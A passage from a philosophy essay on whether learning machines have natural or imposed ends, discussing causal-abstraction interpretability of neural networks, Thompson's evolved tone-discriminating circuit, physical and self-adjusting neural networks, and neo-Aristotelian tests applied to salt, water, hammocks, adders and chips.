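Because no layer loses information, the input can always be recovered from the internal state. An unrestricted mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's intermediate steps and match them to a state that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The theorem is narrower than Searle's example of the wall because its last assumption requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers, so it does not imply that a cat-sorting chip runs WordStar.

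The experiments went further than the theorem. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm about givers and receivers perfectly matched untrained language models, whose weights were still random. It also matched fully trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well. The largest model had 410 million weights and began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect results for this model throughout training, while linear mappings came close to those results only once it was fully trained.

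In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see the theorem as a stronger version of the original triviality argument. The theorem's mappings meet Chalmers's requirement that states cause one another in the right pattern, yet the trivial matches remain.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all these algorithms, because each mapping gives us a way to control the network. But they deny that every such true statement is a good explanation. If a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, in that both pairs match or neither does, we might suppose that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect the child to manage with arrows too. A good explanation of a network should likewise let us predict how it will handle new cases, and Geiger and colleagues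 expect this only if the algorithm uses states that are "native" to how the network works.

### Restrictions that follow from powers

A believer in powers can say that a "native" ability is one the network has by itself. In the experiments, the researchers' computer applies a mapping to the network's internal state, exchanges one part and then reverses the mapping before the network continues. The mapping is therefore part of the computation, and one with eight layers may supply the ability being tested. In that case, an untrained language model is like Martin's dead wire. Together with a trained mapping, it can work out who received something from Kristi, but it does not have that power by itself.

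Oderberg's account of powers justifies counting only mappings that work in new cases. If a power is indifferent to circumstances within its range, a power to find the receiver in a sentence should not depend on whether the name is Juana or Maria. Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping that failed on sentences with names absent from its training data. They regard the mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, which means fitting particular examples without capturing a general pattern.

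One could also restrict mappings to linear ones. In most networks, each layer begins by forming weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so it can respond directly to a part of the state that is itself a weighted sum. This is a reason to prefer linear mappings for such networks, but not a general principle about powers. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, and someone who believes in powers has no reason to deny that these networks really store the sequences.

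Linear mappings can also find features that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes. A linear mapping can still combine it with the part of the state that controls whether the model writes "is" or "are". An experimenter who used this mapping would seem to find that the model chooses the verb by gender.

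Something similar happened with real sums in Llama. People who add 27 and 64 carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and Sutter and colleagues found a mapping that seemed to locate a record of this carry in the model. When they changed the record, Llama's answer went from 91 to 81, which is the sum without the carry. But when they removed that part of the internal state, Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it apparently did not need the supposed record to add.

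A believer in powers could therefore require that removing a feature makes the network worse at its task. The key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network pass this test, while the supposed carry in Llama seems to fail it. The test is imperfect because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and it is better evidence of which powers a network is exercising than of which it has. A hospital's emergency generator, for example, has the power to run the lights even though removing it makes no difference while the mains supply is working.

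With these restrictions, researchers can discover an algorithm in a trained network in much the same sense as they can discover a gate's pattern of responses. But in an ordinary digital chip, the algorithm's neurons are not separate physical parts. The same circuits calculate the activity of one neuron after another and store the results as charge. The powers behind the algorithm therefore belong to the chip as a whole while it runs the program.

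## Devices whose learned behavior depends on their particular materials

Engineers can copy a trained network from one digital chip to another because small physical differences rarely affect a digital circuit's output. A transistor that conducts slightly better than its neighbour still produces the same 0s and 1s. In some other devices, such differences affect what the device has learned. An ability that depends on one particular piece of silicon might seem to belong to that silicon in a way that the cat-sorting chip's ability does not.

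### A circuit that evolved on a chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson 1997) describes in detail the classic example, an experiment from 1996. Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, in which the contents of a memory determine how the circuits work. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a logical function and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

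The chip had to tell apart two tones, which reached it as voltages that alternated between high and low either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. It was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This was hard because the chip had no clock or external parts to measure time, and a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

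Thompson did not design the circuit. He started with 50 random strings of digits and had a computer improve them:

1. The computer loaded each string into the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
2. It scored the resulting circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings from the current 50. The higher a string's score, the more likely it was to be a parent.
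4. It repeated these steps for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, and by generation 2,800 this had reversed. The last faults disappeared around generation 4,100.

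The cells were not acting as logic gates. The chip's designers meant each gate's output to be either fully high or fully low, but the transistors inside can also produce voltages in between. Thompson's scoring rewarded any behaviour that helped separate the tones, even if a digital designer would not have allowed it.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. He could fix 68 cells at once without any effect, which left 32. Some of these 32 had no path of wires and gates to the circuit's output. Fixing one such cell severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. A wiring diagram is enough to explain a NAND gate, but it would leave out part of what made this circuit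 work.

Thompson then loaded the final 50 strings into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% lower there, but another of the 50 was within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the chip performed perfectly in the new corner. The circuit therefore depended on its exact location, but not very heavily. Thompson expected similar trouble when moving circuits between chips and planned to evolve them on about ten chips at once, so that the results would work on any chip of that type.

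The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly within about 5 degrees of 31°C, the range in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the fast tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. This makes sense because the circuit could measure time only by how quickly its parts responded, and that speed changes with temperature.

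### Physical neural networks

Researchers now train many kinds of material to do similar work. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) defines a physical neural network as a physical system with adjustable weights that can learn a computing task. At least part of the system must be analog, meaning it uses continuously varying quantities instead of digits. Some of these networks copy the mathematical operations of a digital network one by one. Others let a material respond as it naturally does, and training makes the response useful.

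An early example of the more natural kind used a suspended metal plate to recognise handwritten digits. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, trained it as follows:

1. A computer turns the image into a changing force, using a set of adjustable numbers, and applies the force to the plate.
2. The plate vibrates, and a microphone records the vibration as the output.
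3. The computer compares the output with the right answer.
4. It uses an approximate digital model of the plate to estimate how each adjustable number affected the error.
5. It changes the numbers to reduce the error, then goes on to the next image.

The signal went through the plate three times, and the system identified 87% of new images correctly. When the researchers left out the plate and retrained the rest of the system, it did no better than guessing, so most of the processing must have happened in the metal. A circuit built around a transistor reached 93%. A system that combined laser pulses with digital processing reached 97%, compared with about 90% for the digital part alone.

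Training the plate system adjusted the numbers that shaped the force to suit the way this particular plate vibrates, while the plate itself stayed the same.

Training has to include the real material because models of it are never perfect. Wright and colleagues also trained a laser system to recognise spoken vowels. The real system got at most about 40% right when they trained it using only a digital model, which they considered remarkably accurate, and 93% right when they used the real system in step 2.

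Progress since then has been uneven. Physical neural networks remain "confined to small-scale laboratory demonstrations" (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025, *Training of physical neural networks*), and no training method yet works as well for large ones as the standard method does for digital networks. A microwave device in *Ultrafast microwave sensing and automatic recognition of dynamic objects in open world* (2026) correctly identified about 94% of handwritten digits when there were five possible digits, but only 79% with ten. *On-chip Multimode Opto-electronic Neural Network* (2026) reports 92.1% on a benchmark task for a chip that, like Thompson's, improved through random changes and selection. The laser trained in *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (Skalli, Sunada and colleagues, 2025) beat a simple digital classifier on handwritten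 digits, and the same equipment did much worse with the laser switched off.

King, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks*, attribute part of the gap between physical and digital networks to outdated training methods. Their networks of oscillators, trained with modern methods, recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits, though only in simulation.

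Differences between copies of a device are a persistent problem. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) reports that settings fitted to one light-based chip had an error of about one part in a million on that chip but did not work reliably on others. Settings fitted to sixteen varied chips at once had the lowest average error on new chips.

### Networks that adjust themselves

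Thompson and Wright's team both used an ordinary computer to train their devices. The network that Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues built for *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2023) changes its own weights. Each of its 32 adjustable connections has a capacitor, and the voltage stored there is the connection's weight. Raising that voltage makes a transistor in the connection conduct better.

The network exists in two copies, and each transistor shares its capacitor with the matching transistor in the other copy. Both copies receive the same input voltages. In the *free* copy, the output settles wherever the currents take it. In the *clamped* copy, the researchers hold the output at the target or push it part of the way there. A small circuit beside each pair of transistors then changes the stored voltage at a rate proportional to

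(voltage across the free transistor)² − (voltage across the clamped transistor)²

Suppose one connection runs from a 0.4-volt input to the output, and another runs from the output to ground, at 0 volts. The free output is 0.1 volts and the target is 0.2 volts.

| Connection | Free | Clamped | Difference of squares | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 0.3 V | 0.2 V | 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 | Conducts better |
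| Output to ground | 0.1 V | 0.2 V | 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 | Conducts worse |

Both changes raise the free output towards 0.2 volts, and they stop once the two copies agree. Each pair of transistors responds only to its own voltages, so nothing has to calculate an error for the whole network.

The network learned "exclusive or" in about five seconds. After training, its voltages settle on an answer in about a microsecond. The researchers choose the inputs and targets and can switch learning on and off.

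Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* that nobody had built a network of this nonlinear kind with more than 32 connections by late 2026. In their simulations, a network with 1,247 transistors correctly identified 353 of 360 small images of digits. It still got 96.9% right when they added measurement noise and small differences between transistors. A simulated network with 13,664 transistors learned to produce new grammatical sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens.

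### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls computation *mortal* if it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but in return the same model can run on many machines and outlast all of them. Hinton suggests that analog machines could learn with very little power if we gave up this advantage. What such a machine had learned would be lost when its hardware failed, though it could first be transferred to a newer machine, for example by training the newer machine on the older one's answers.

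The devices described above are mortal to different degrees. A computer can store the numbers that Wright and colleagues' system learned, but they are of little use without a similar plate. Thompson's circuit worked less well after it was moved, but then recovered. Dillavou and colleagues' network can lose what it has learned even while its hardware works, because the voltages on its capacitors drift. The cat-sorting chip can keep its weights in permanent memory, so it retains what it has learned when switched off.

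Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a stronger claim about brains in a paper on consciousness (abstract quoted in New Savanna, 2025). They hold that in a brain "the substrate is the algorithm" (quoted in Closer to Truth). On their view, voltages across cell membranes, flows of ions and the diffusion of chemicals carry out the computation, with no separate layer of software. Anyone who wants to build something like a conscious machine may therefore need to look for the right kind of matter, in which computation is an intrinsic property and not a description added from outside (Research in Estonia, 2026).

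The blog SelfAwarePatterns replies that software is just a configuration of hardware, so the algorithm is always the substrate when a program runs. On this view, computers are special only because we can reconfigure them quickly. One reader objected that physically changing how a brain works also changes what it computes, whereas the same software can run on different machines.

The blog is right that a program has no effects apart from some physical arrangement, but the reader has identified a real difference in how closely the computation depends on the material. "The substrate is the algorithm" can mean that no separate program directs the physical changes, which is true of Dillavou and colleagues' self-adjusting network. It can also mean that no other material could compute the same function, but this is false of networks like Pandey and colleagues', which classify digits even though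 they exist only as simulations on digital computers. In Piccinini's terms, the function is medium-independent even if a particular way of learning it is not. Brains may be harder to imitate, but the absence of a software layer does not show that they are.

### Natural powers and a chosen task

Thompson's circuit clearly works because of natural powers. It measures time by how charge and current behave in one corner of a chip, and it uses effects between cells that no wire connects. But it does not follow that telling tones apart is a natural end of the silicon. A walking stick may depend on the natural bend of one branch, which may suit its owner better than any other, but supporting a walker is still not an end of the branch.

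Thompson chose the tones and had to choose the scoring carefully. Earlier experiments, in which he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. He also adjusted the formula so that a circuit that simply copied its input would score zero, because such circuits otherwise did just well enough to block further progress. The evolved circuit determined which voltage went with which tone, but only because Thompson had no preference and his formula gave the same score either way. This is why the best circuit's output could reverse during the experiment.

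If a device's behavior depends on a particular piece of material, that may even count against its having a natural end. Neo-Aristotelians think a thing has its intrinsic ends because of the kind of thing it is, so one piece of silicon should have the same ends as another. Both corners of Thompson's chip were made of the same materials, yet the same string of digits worked better in one than in the other. The difference must come from small variations between the corners, not from the nature of silicon.

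A neo-Aristotelian could answer that things of one kind may have the same natural power to different degrees, as hot water dissolves more than cold water. This explains well why the corners differ, but the power that varies is something like conductivity, which is not a power to tell tones apart. The light-based chips raise a similar difficulty. Settings that work on every chip of a type are the easiest to copy, while settings that are hard to copy depend on features that other chips of the same type lack.

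The argument for natural ends is stronger for the self-adjusting networks. Nobody calculates their weights, and no outside program selects the best version. Once the inputs and targets are in place, the connections change until the two copies agree, and the network can learn again after damage. This looks more like Kodaj's plastic and persistent dispositions than anything in Thompson's circuit does. A defender could add that the learning is still the network's own when someone else chooses the task, just as a child's ability to learn sums is the child's own even though a teacher chooses which ones to practise.

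This reply narrows the gap. The network has its own tendency to bring the two copies into agreement, and an exact duplicate would have it too. But the tendency is the same whether the targets follow "exclusive or" or some other rule the network can learn. In Oderberg's terms, the choice of rule is a circumstance to which the power is indifferent, so if the network has an end, it is agreement with whatever target somebody supplies.

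Even this tendency depends partly on design. The currents settle without help into a pattern that roughly minimises wasted power, a good example of what a neo-Aristotelian would call a natural end. But the stored voltages change in the right direction only because engineers put a suitable circuit beside each pair of transistors. If they had reversed the sign in the circuit's formula, the same materials would have made the copies diverge.

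A network could also learn from rewards instead of targets. In *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, Dillavou and Mishra (2025) simulated a self-adjusting network that moved around a grid of nine squares, one of which gave a large reward. It found a best strategy in eight of ten runs. The researchers chose which square to reward but didn't specify the right moves. The method also needed outside equipment to pick the largest output, make occasional random moves and store the previous square. Dillavou and Mishra think a future network could learn to do some of this itself.

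The reward would then be the main thing people impose. A network whose reward was something it needed to keep working, such as its own power supply, would better support the case for natural ends. Dillavou and Mishra point out that saving energy and recovering from damage matter to living things, and that physical networks could train for both. But their simulated network would keep working even if it never found the right square.

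## Where natural ends stop and imposed ends begin

A network that learned to protect its own power supply would depend on its success much as an animal does, but engineers would still have built it and chosen the reward. It is hard to say whether its end would be natural or imposed, partly because philosophers separate the two in different ways. Their arguments rely on at least five tests:

- Origin: did someone make the thing?
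- Upkeep: does its tendency last only while someone maintains it?
- Reducibility: does its power come entirely from its parts and their arrangement?
- Substitution: would the same arrangement in a different material have the same tendency?
- Interpretation: does the end exist only for someone who uses or interprets the thing?

A "yes" on any of the tests counts in favour of an imposed end. The tests give the same result for a hammock of living vines but different results for water from a laboratory, and their results differ even more for machines that learn.

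### Origin

If someone made a thing for a purpose, that purpose explains why the thing exists, so we readily trace its end to the maker. *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts* attributes a subtler reason to Aquinas. An artifact is what it is partly because of the artisan's contribution, which makes it less of a unity than a natural thing, which is what it is because of its form alone.

Water made in a laboratory is the hardest case. A chemist can make it by burning hydrogen in oxygen, and it dissolves salt exactly as rainwater does. It would be odd if dissolving salt were an end of rainwater but not of laboratory water. Feser therefore treats a thing's origin as secondary, and he says the same about new breeds of dog.

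Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, finds a similar view in Aristotle, who separates how a thing came to be from what governs its behaviour once it exists. An olive tree lives as an olive tree even if a farmer planted it, and ice is natural even if someone made it on purpose. Papandreou argues that some natural things can come about only through human skill. Theriac, an old drug with dozens of hard-to-find ingredients, would almost certainly never form by chance. But it is a mixture, and Aristotle held that every part of a true mixture is the same material as the whole. Such materials have natures of their own, including capacities to melt, solidify or bend.

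By this reasoning, purified silicon is natural no matter how much industrial processing it has undergone. A piece of silicon cut in half is still silicon, unlike an adder, which stops being an adder when it is cut in half.

Feser argues that natural objects are not artifacts, so God does not relate to them as an artificer. Gaine replies that Aquinas repeatedly compared God to an artificer, while holding that God, unlike a human craftsman, can give a thing its own substantial form and ends.

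The disagreement is partly verbal. Feser had already written in 2011 that natural things are artifacts of God if that means only that God created them according to patterns in the divine mind. He objects to treating them like watches, whose parts have no natural tendency to work together. He and Gaine therefore agree that a thing can have both a maker and an intrinsic end. Humans make such things when they synthesize water or breed dogs, and the question for machines is whether humans can make them in any other way.

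Aquinas thought that a loaf of bread has a substantial form, although a baker made it, because baking guides natural processes in the ingredients. *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture*, an essay in The European Conservative, takes this example from the philosopher Michael Rota. It infers that an AI system could be a substance if its structure came from the natural processes of its parts in a similar way, and mentions organic and quantum computers as possible cases.

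This is speculative, and the essay sets the strict condition that the parts lose their own substantial forms, as hydrogen and oxygen do when they become water. Wiring transistors together doesn't meet that condition. Growing a silicon crystal from molten silicon is more like baking, but it produces silicon rather than a computer.

### Upkeep

Feser points out that Tarzan has to keep retying the hammock. If a tendency belongs to a thing's nature, nobody should need to keep imposing it. Koons gives this idea a theoretical basis. On his view, a substantial form is a power that a structure confers on its elements, and this power causes the whole to come into being and to persist, whereas nothing in the vines makes a hammock persist.

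But many artifacts last without upkeep. Feser admits that the difference between art and nature is "less dramatic" in a hammock of dead vines. A chip with its weights in permanent memory can still sort pictures after years in a drawer. Memory that stores digits as charge on capacitors is more like the living hammock, which needs retying, because the charge soon leaks away and has to be rewritten many times a second. But the computer does this rewriting itself as long as the power is on.

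A reader of Feser's 2014 post raised a harder case, bacteria modified to produce insulin. Nobody has to modify each new bacterium. Another reader replied that they are still *E. coli* with a new trait, which seems right but leaves open whether making insulin is now one of their ends. Insulin does not benefit the bacterium, yet the bacterium makes it with the same machinery it uses for its own proteins. Bacteria often lose such added genes over many generations unless someone keeps selecting the ones that have them. Whether the trait needs upkeep may therefore depend on whether we consider one bacterium or a long line of descendants.

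Living things also need outside help. Papandreou notes that Aristotle thought growth and digestion depend on the environment and on what enters the animal, and that they continue while it sleeps. The test must therefore distinguish help that a thing uses from work that someone does against its tendencies. A vine uses rain, while Tarzan works against the vines' growth. This distinction explains the hammock well, but it groups the chip in the drawer with the vine. Constant upkeep is good evidence that an end is imposed, but we can infer little from its absence, since a stone wall may last longer than any vine.

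### Reducibility

Feser relies most on reducibility. Simpson (2023) explains in *Hylomorphism* why it matters to neo-Aristotelians. He argues that if a thing with parts has irreducible powers that affect what happens in nature, it must have a substantial form that transforms its matter. Without such powers, saying that the whole has its own end could just be a way of describing what its parts do together.

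Water is also a difficult case because it looks like something new: hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds flames, but water puts many fires out. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser considers the objection that water is nothing but hydrogen and oxygen, which quantum mechanics explains. One neo-Aristotelian answer is that the two elements no longer exist as such in water. But chemists explain water's powers by how the atoms share electrons, and they explain salt's solubility in a similar way. Breidenbach and Sadasivan (2025) state the resulting general objection that substantial forms are supposed to confer irreducible powers without any clear relation to a thing's microscopic constituents, which seems to violate the usual standards of naturalistic explanation.

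Whether water and salt are as reducible as an adder depends on what we count as an arrangement. They are if sharing electrons is just one more relation between atoms, but they may not be if it changes what the atoms are. Chemists can agree on every detail of the bond and still disagree about which view is right.

Feser's fallback is that even if some form of atomism were true, it would only move substantial forms down to the level of atoms or particles. Natural ends would then survive, but a vine would be an arrangement just as a hammock is, so the test would no longer separate the two as Feser wants.

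In a 2020 review of Feser's *Aristotle's Revenge*, Monte Ransome Johnson objects that Feser defines the mechanical picture of nature only in negative terms, as the opposite of Aristotelian doctrine. This matters for computers because, if "machine" simply means something with no substantial form or intrinsic end, calling a computer a machine is no reason to think it lacks them.

Johnson also thinks that Feser ignores Aristotle's interest in mechanics. Aristotle, or an early member of his school, wrote the oldest surviving textbook on mechanical problems, which later influenced Descartes. Feser's bibliography lists only one work by Aristotle, and Johnson concludes that the book's philosophy is more scholastic than Aristotelian. Feser therefore can't rely on Aristotle's authority for the claim that studying how parts interact always explains a watch completely but never a vine. This does not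 refute Feser, who accepts that natural things are machine-like in some respects and that studying how their parts interact is part of explaining them.

### Substitution

Searle's comparison of computers with carburettors and the argument that copying weights cannot copy a material's ends both rely on substituting one material for another. If an end comes from what a material is, the same arrangement in another material should lack it. Magnesium oxide has the same crystal structure as table salt but hardly dissolves in water. Hydrogen sulphide has a bent molecule like water's, with sulphur in place of oxygen, but is a gas at room temperature. Adders, however, still add when made from different materials, and engineers built them from electrical relays before there were transistors.

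Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, quotes a remark by Aristotle that fits this test: crafts use fire only as an instrument, whereas nature also uses it as a material. A smith can replace one source of heat with another, but an animal's warmth is part of the animal.

Hearts are a serious problem for substitution as a test of whether an end is imposed. A pump of plastic and metal can do much of a heart's work, so pumping blood survives a change of material. This shows only that pumping is not an end of muscle as such, which a neo-Aristotelian can readily accept because the end comes from the heart's role in the animal. It does not show that someone imposed the end on the natural heart.

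The test can also fail in the other direction, because a walking stick's end is imposed even if only one particular branch can serve as the stick. The test shows whether an end belongs to a certain material, but not whether it belongs to a whole that the material is part of.

### Interpretation

Searle uses interpretation to distinguish the meaning of a sentence from that of a thought. Preston revises this test for computers, whose digits depend on their designers rather than on whoever observes them.

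Things that serve a purpose by accident are the hardest to classify. Feser argues that a heap of dead vines that happens to hold back water is not a dam, because nobody built it for that purpose. By contrast, Papandreou says that stones falling into water during an earthquake may form a sort of dam, which illustrates how something usually made by art can come about by chance. Aristotle's own example is a tripod that falls, lands on its feet and serves as a seat. Later commentators replaced the tripod with a stone that changes shape as it falls. Papandreou argues that the result really is a seat, but that a house is too complex to come about by chance.

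Feser and Papandreou can agree about what the stones and vines do, but they disagree about whether belonging to an artificial kind requires a maker with the right intention. Even if Papandreou is right that it doesn't, a fallen stone is presumably *for* sitting only because there are creatures that sit. So an end can depend on users in general without depending on any maker's intentions.

A thing's end can also depend on a user who interprets nothing. A swallow's nest is for holding eggs, but Aristotle thought that animals build without art, inquiry or deliberation. Papandreou does not count the nest as a natural being because, unlike the swallow, it has no inner principle governing its behaviour. So the nest's end seems to come from outside it, although nobody assigned that end. Such an end does not clearly fit either side of Searle's contrast between what is intrinsic and what depends on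 an observer.

### Six things and five tests

The table applies the tests to six examples, each with a supposed end. "Yes" again counts in favour of an imposed end.

| Thing and supposed end | Did someone make it? | Does it need upkeep? | Is its power reducible? | Does the end survive substitution? | Is the end only for a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt: dissolving in water | No | No | Contested | No | No |
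| Synthesised water: dissolving salt | Yes | No | Contested | No | No |
| Hammock of living vines: holding a sleeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8-bit adder: adding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Network on an ordinary chip: sorting cats from dogs | Contested | No | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| Thompson's circuit: telling two tones apart | Contested | Contested | Yes | Contested | Contested |

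Salt and water are contested under reducibility because of the disagreement about chemical bonds.

The origin of the last two devices is contested because people built the hardware and chose the task, but nobody wrote the network's weights or designed Thompson's circuit. On Papandreou's account of art in Aristotle, someone who has mastered an art knows *why* a procedure works, while someone with only experience knows *that* it works. Thompson knew why selection should improve his circuits, but he had to study the final circuit to find out how it worked, so it may not be a product of art in the strict sense. However, a house built from experience alone is still an artifact, because nothing inside it governs its behaviour as a house.

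Papandreou also discusses a cousin who assembles an IKEA bookcase without needing to understand the design, because the designer's knowledge reaches the bookcase through the instructions. A training procedure resembles the cousin, except that no designer knew what the finished product would look like. This difference makes it harder to say who made the network's method, but it gives no reason to think that sorting cats is a natural end.

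Thompson's circuit probably needs no upkeep, though this depends on how we think of temperature. The circuit worked perfectly only within a narrow temperature range, so someone might have to heat or cool the room. But the right temperature is probably better seen as a condition for using the material's natural power than as upkeep. Salt also needs suitable conditions to dissolve, and a cold room does not erase the string of digits that sets up the circuit.

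Substitution gives an even less clear result. The circuit worked less well in another corner of the same chip, so its way of telling the tones apart depends on the particular material. But an engineer could easily do the same task with an ordinary filter made from other materials.

The circuit is still reducible to its parts, even though its wiring does not fully explain it. Unconnected cells affect one another, but these effects are physical relations between parts and do not indicate a power that the parts could not explain.

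The answers under interpretation are contested because part of what each machine does depends on people and part does not. The adder's responses to voltages do not depend on a user, but its digits do. Searle would therefore answer "yes", and someone who identifies computation with the pattern of responses would answer "no". The network's label "cat" depends on English speakers, although its separation of the pictures into two groups does not. Thompson's circuit has the best claim to a "no", since the tones and the output voltages differ physically even if nobody reads them as 0 and 1. But this shows only that the circuit has the power to tell the tones apart without a user. Thompson selected that power from the many others a circuit might have had, and the tests were meant to settle whether exercising it is the circuit's end.

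Feser would count the ends of salt and water as natural and those of the other four as imposed. Reducibility gives this result only if he is right about chemical bonds. Substitution nearly gives the same result without that assumption, but the artificial heart shows that substitution is an unreliable guide to natural ends.

### Between nature and art

The tests may disagree because there are more than two kinds of case. Lauzon argues that many recent scholars oversimplify Aristotle by recognising only two sorts of goal-directed change, in which a thing either realises its own nature or is used arbitrarily by someone else. Her main opponent is Monte Johnson, who also reviewed Feser. In a 2005 book, Johnson contrasted a horse's own ends, such as life and reproduction, with racing and gambling. Lauzon replies that a horse also has a place in a food chain. The good order of its ecosystem is not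 simply the horse's own good, but the horse's contribution to that order is much less arbitrary than its use in gambling.

Lauzon separates three distinctions that she thinks Johnson runs together:

- A cause is explanatory if it produces its effect because of what it is. A builder's skill explains a house, while the builder's pale skin is incidental.
- A cause is internal or external according to where it is. A builder standing inside a house is internal in this sense.
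- A cause is intrinsic if it is essentially one with the thing it changes, as Aristotle thought a soul is with a living body.

A craftsman helps to explain what he makes but is not an intrinsic cause of it, wherever he stands. An imposed end can likewise help to explain a device. The choice of task helps to explain the structure of Thompson's circuit, just as the builder's skill helps to explain the house.

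Lauzon also shows that something external can start a natural change. If someone removes the support from under a heavy object, Aristotle calls that person only an incidental cause of the fall. He compares two people who are "capable" of scientific thought: an ignorant man who could become a scientist, and a sleeping scientist who already has the knowledge and only needs to wake up. According to Lauzon, things that move naturally when something else sets them off are like the sleeping scientist.

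An untrained chip resembles the ignorant man, and a trained chip in a drawer resembles the sleeping scientist. Switching on the trained chip lets it use an ability it already has, which is a good reason not to describe its behaviour as something the user does to it from outside.

Aristotle likened a developing embryo to an automaton, whose parts hold a capacity while at rest, but Lauzon distinguishes the two by where their form comes from. The animal's form is already present in the semen, whereas the automaton's comes from an engineer and is foreign to the metal. By this standard, the trained chip belongs with the automaton. Yet a scientist's knowledge may come from teachers and still be the scientist's own. A neo-Aristotelian would probably answer that humans have a natural capacity to learn, which teaching develops. A self-adjusting network also has a learning rule inside it, but engineers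 put it there, which raises the question of whether the rule is the device's own.

Papandreou complicates the division in another way by arguing that Aristotle gave artifacts intrinsic ends. Aristotle argued from art to nature: because building a house is for the sake of an end, and art imitates nature, natural processes are for the sake of ends too. On this reading, artifacts differ from natural things because the principle governing their behaviour is external. Aristotle knew of automata that could move by themselves, but Papandreou counts them as artificial because whoever built them gave them that ability.

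If Papandreou is right, an adder could have adding as an intrinsic end, because adding is part of what an adder is, even though people gave it that end. The silicon in it would not have this end. Feser can object that "adder" names only an arrangement that silicon and metal have taken on, so there is no further thing for the end to belong to. The disagreement is then about which things exist, not what they can do, so measuring the circuit could not settle it.

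### Where each position draws the line

Feser holds that substances have natural ends and that mere arrangements of substances have imposed ones. He can therefore treat a maker, constant upkeep and dependence on a user as clues that a thing's ends are imposed, though none of them is decisive. But he has to defend the claim that the powers of water and vines can't be reduced to those of their parts, however much chemists and biologists explain about the parts. If he grants irreducible powers only to particles, he loses his distinction between a vine and a hammock made of vines. He also has to allow that people might one day make a thinking or calculating device that is a new substance, as bread is, in which case its ends could be natural.

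Searle draws the line between what is intrinsic and what depends on an observer. He can accept that salt dissolves and that gates respond to voltages, but he would not call either effect an end, just as he does not think water wants to reach the bottom of a hill. On his view, even a heart has a function only relative to things people value, such as survival. He therefore gives up the idea that a diseased heart has failed regardless of what anyone thinks. He also has to say that researchers who found trigonometry in a trained network discovered a physical pattern that fits a computation, not a computation in the network itself.

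Tucker draws the line within each device, between what it computes and what it *should* compute, rather than between kinds of things. This handles the machines in the table well, because it explains how a machine's power can be real while the standard of correctness comes from people. But Tucker's theory is about computation, so it does not tell us whether dissolving is an end of salt. He must also give up on finding a complete standard of correctness inside a system, and he accepts that solar systems may compute.

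Bauer, who places intentionality on a continuum from particles to societies, needs no sharp line between natural and imposed ends. Salt, water and the adder would all have powers that represent their manifestations. But representation would then be too common to explain what interests us about the machines. If the adder's power to output 44 represents 44, it does not represent the 300 that a shopkeeper wanted, so that power alone cannot explain why 44 is an error. Bauer could explain the error by appealing to a person's wants or a history of use, but the other positions already do that.

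Someone who follows Armstrong and denies that physical things are directed at anything can say that salt dissolves because of its structure and the laws of nature. On this view, none of the six examples has a natural end, and the hammock and the machines have ends only because people do. This is the simplest account of the table, but it leaves no difference in ends between a vine and a heap of stones, unless evolution or survival can give the vine functions without directedness.

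A view that rejects natural ends also has to account for human purposes. If nothing physical is directed at anything, then human purposes are either not wholly physical or less definite than they seem. Dennett accepts something like the second option. As Feser explains, Dennett follows W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing the foreign word "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. For Quine, no fact settles whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". If a shopkeeper's thoughts are indeterminate in the same way, there may be no exact fact about which end the shopkeeper has imposed on the till. This objection is not fatal, since 44 can still be the wrong total, but someone who rejects natural ends cannot take imposed ends for granted.
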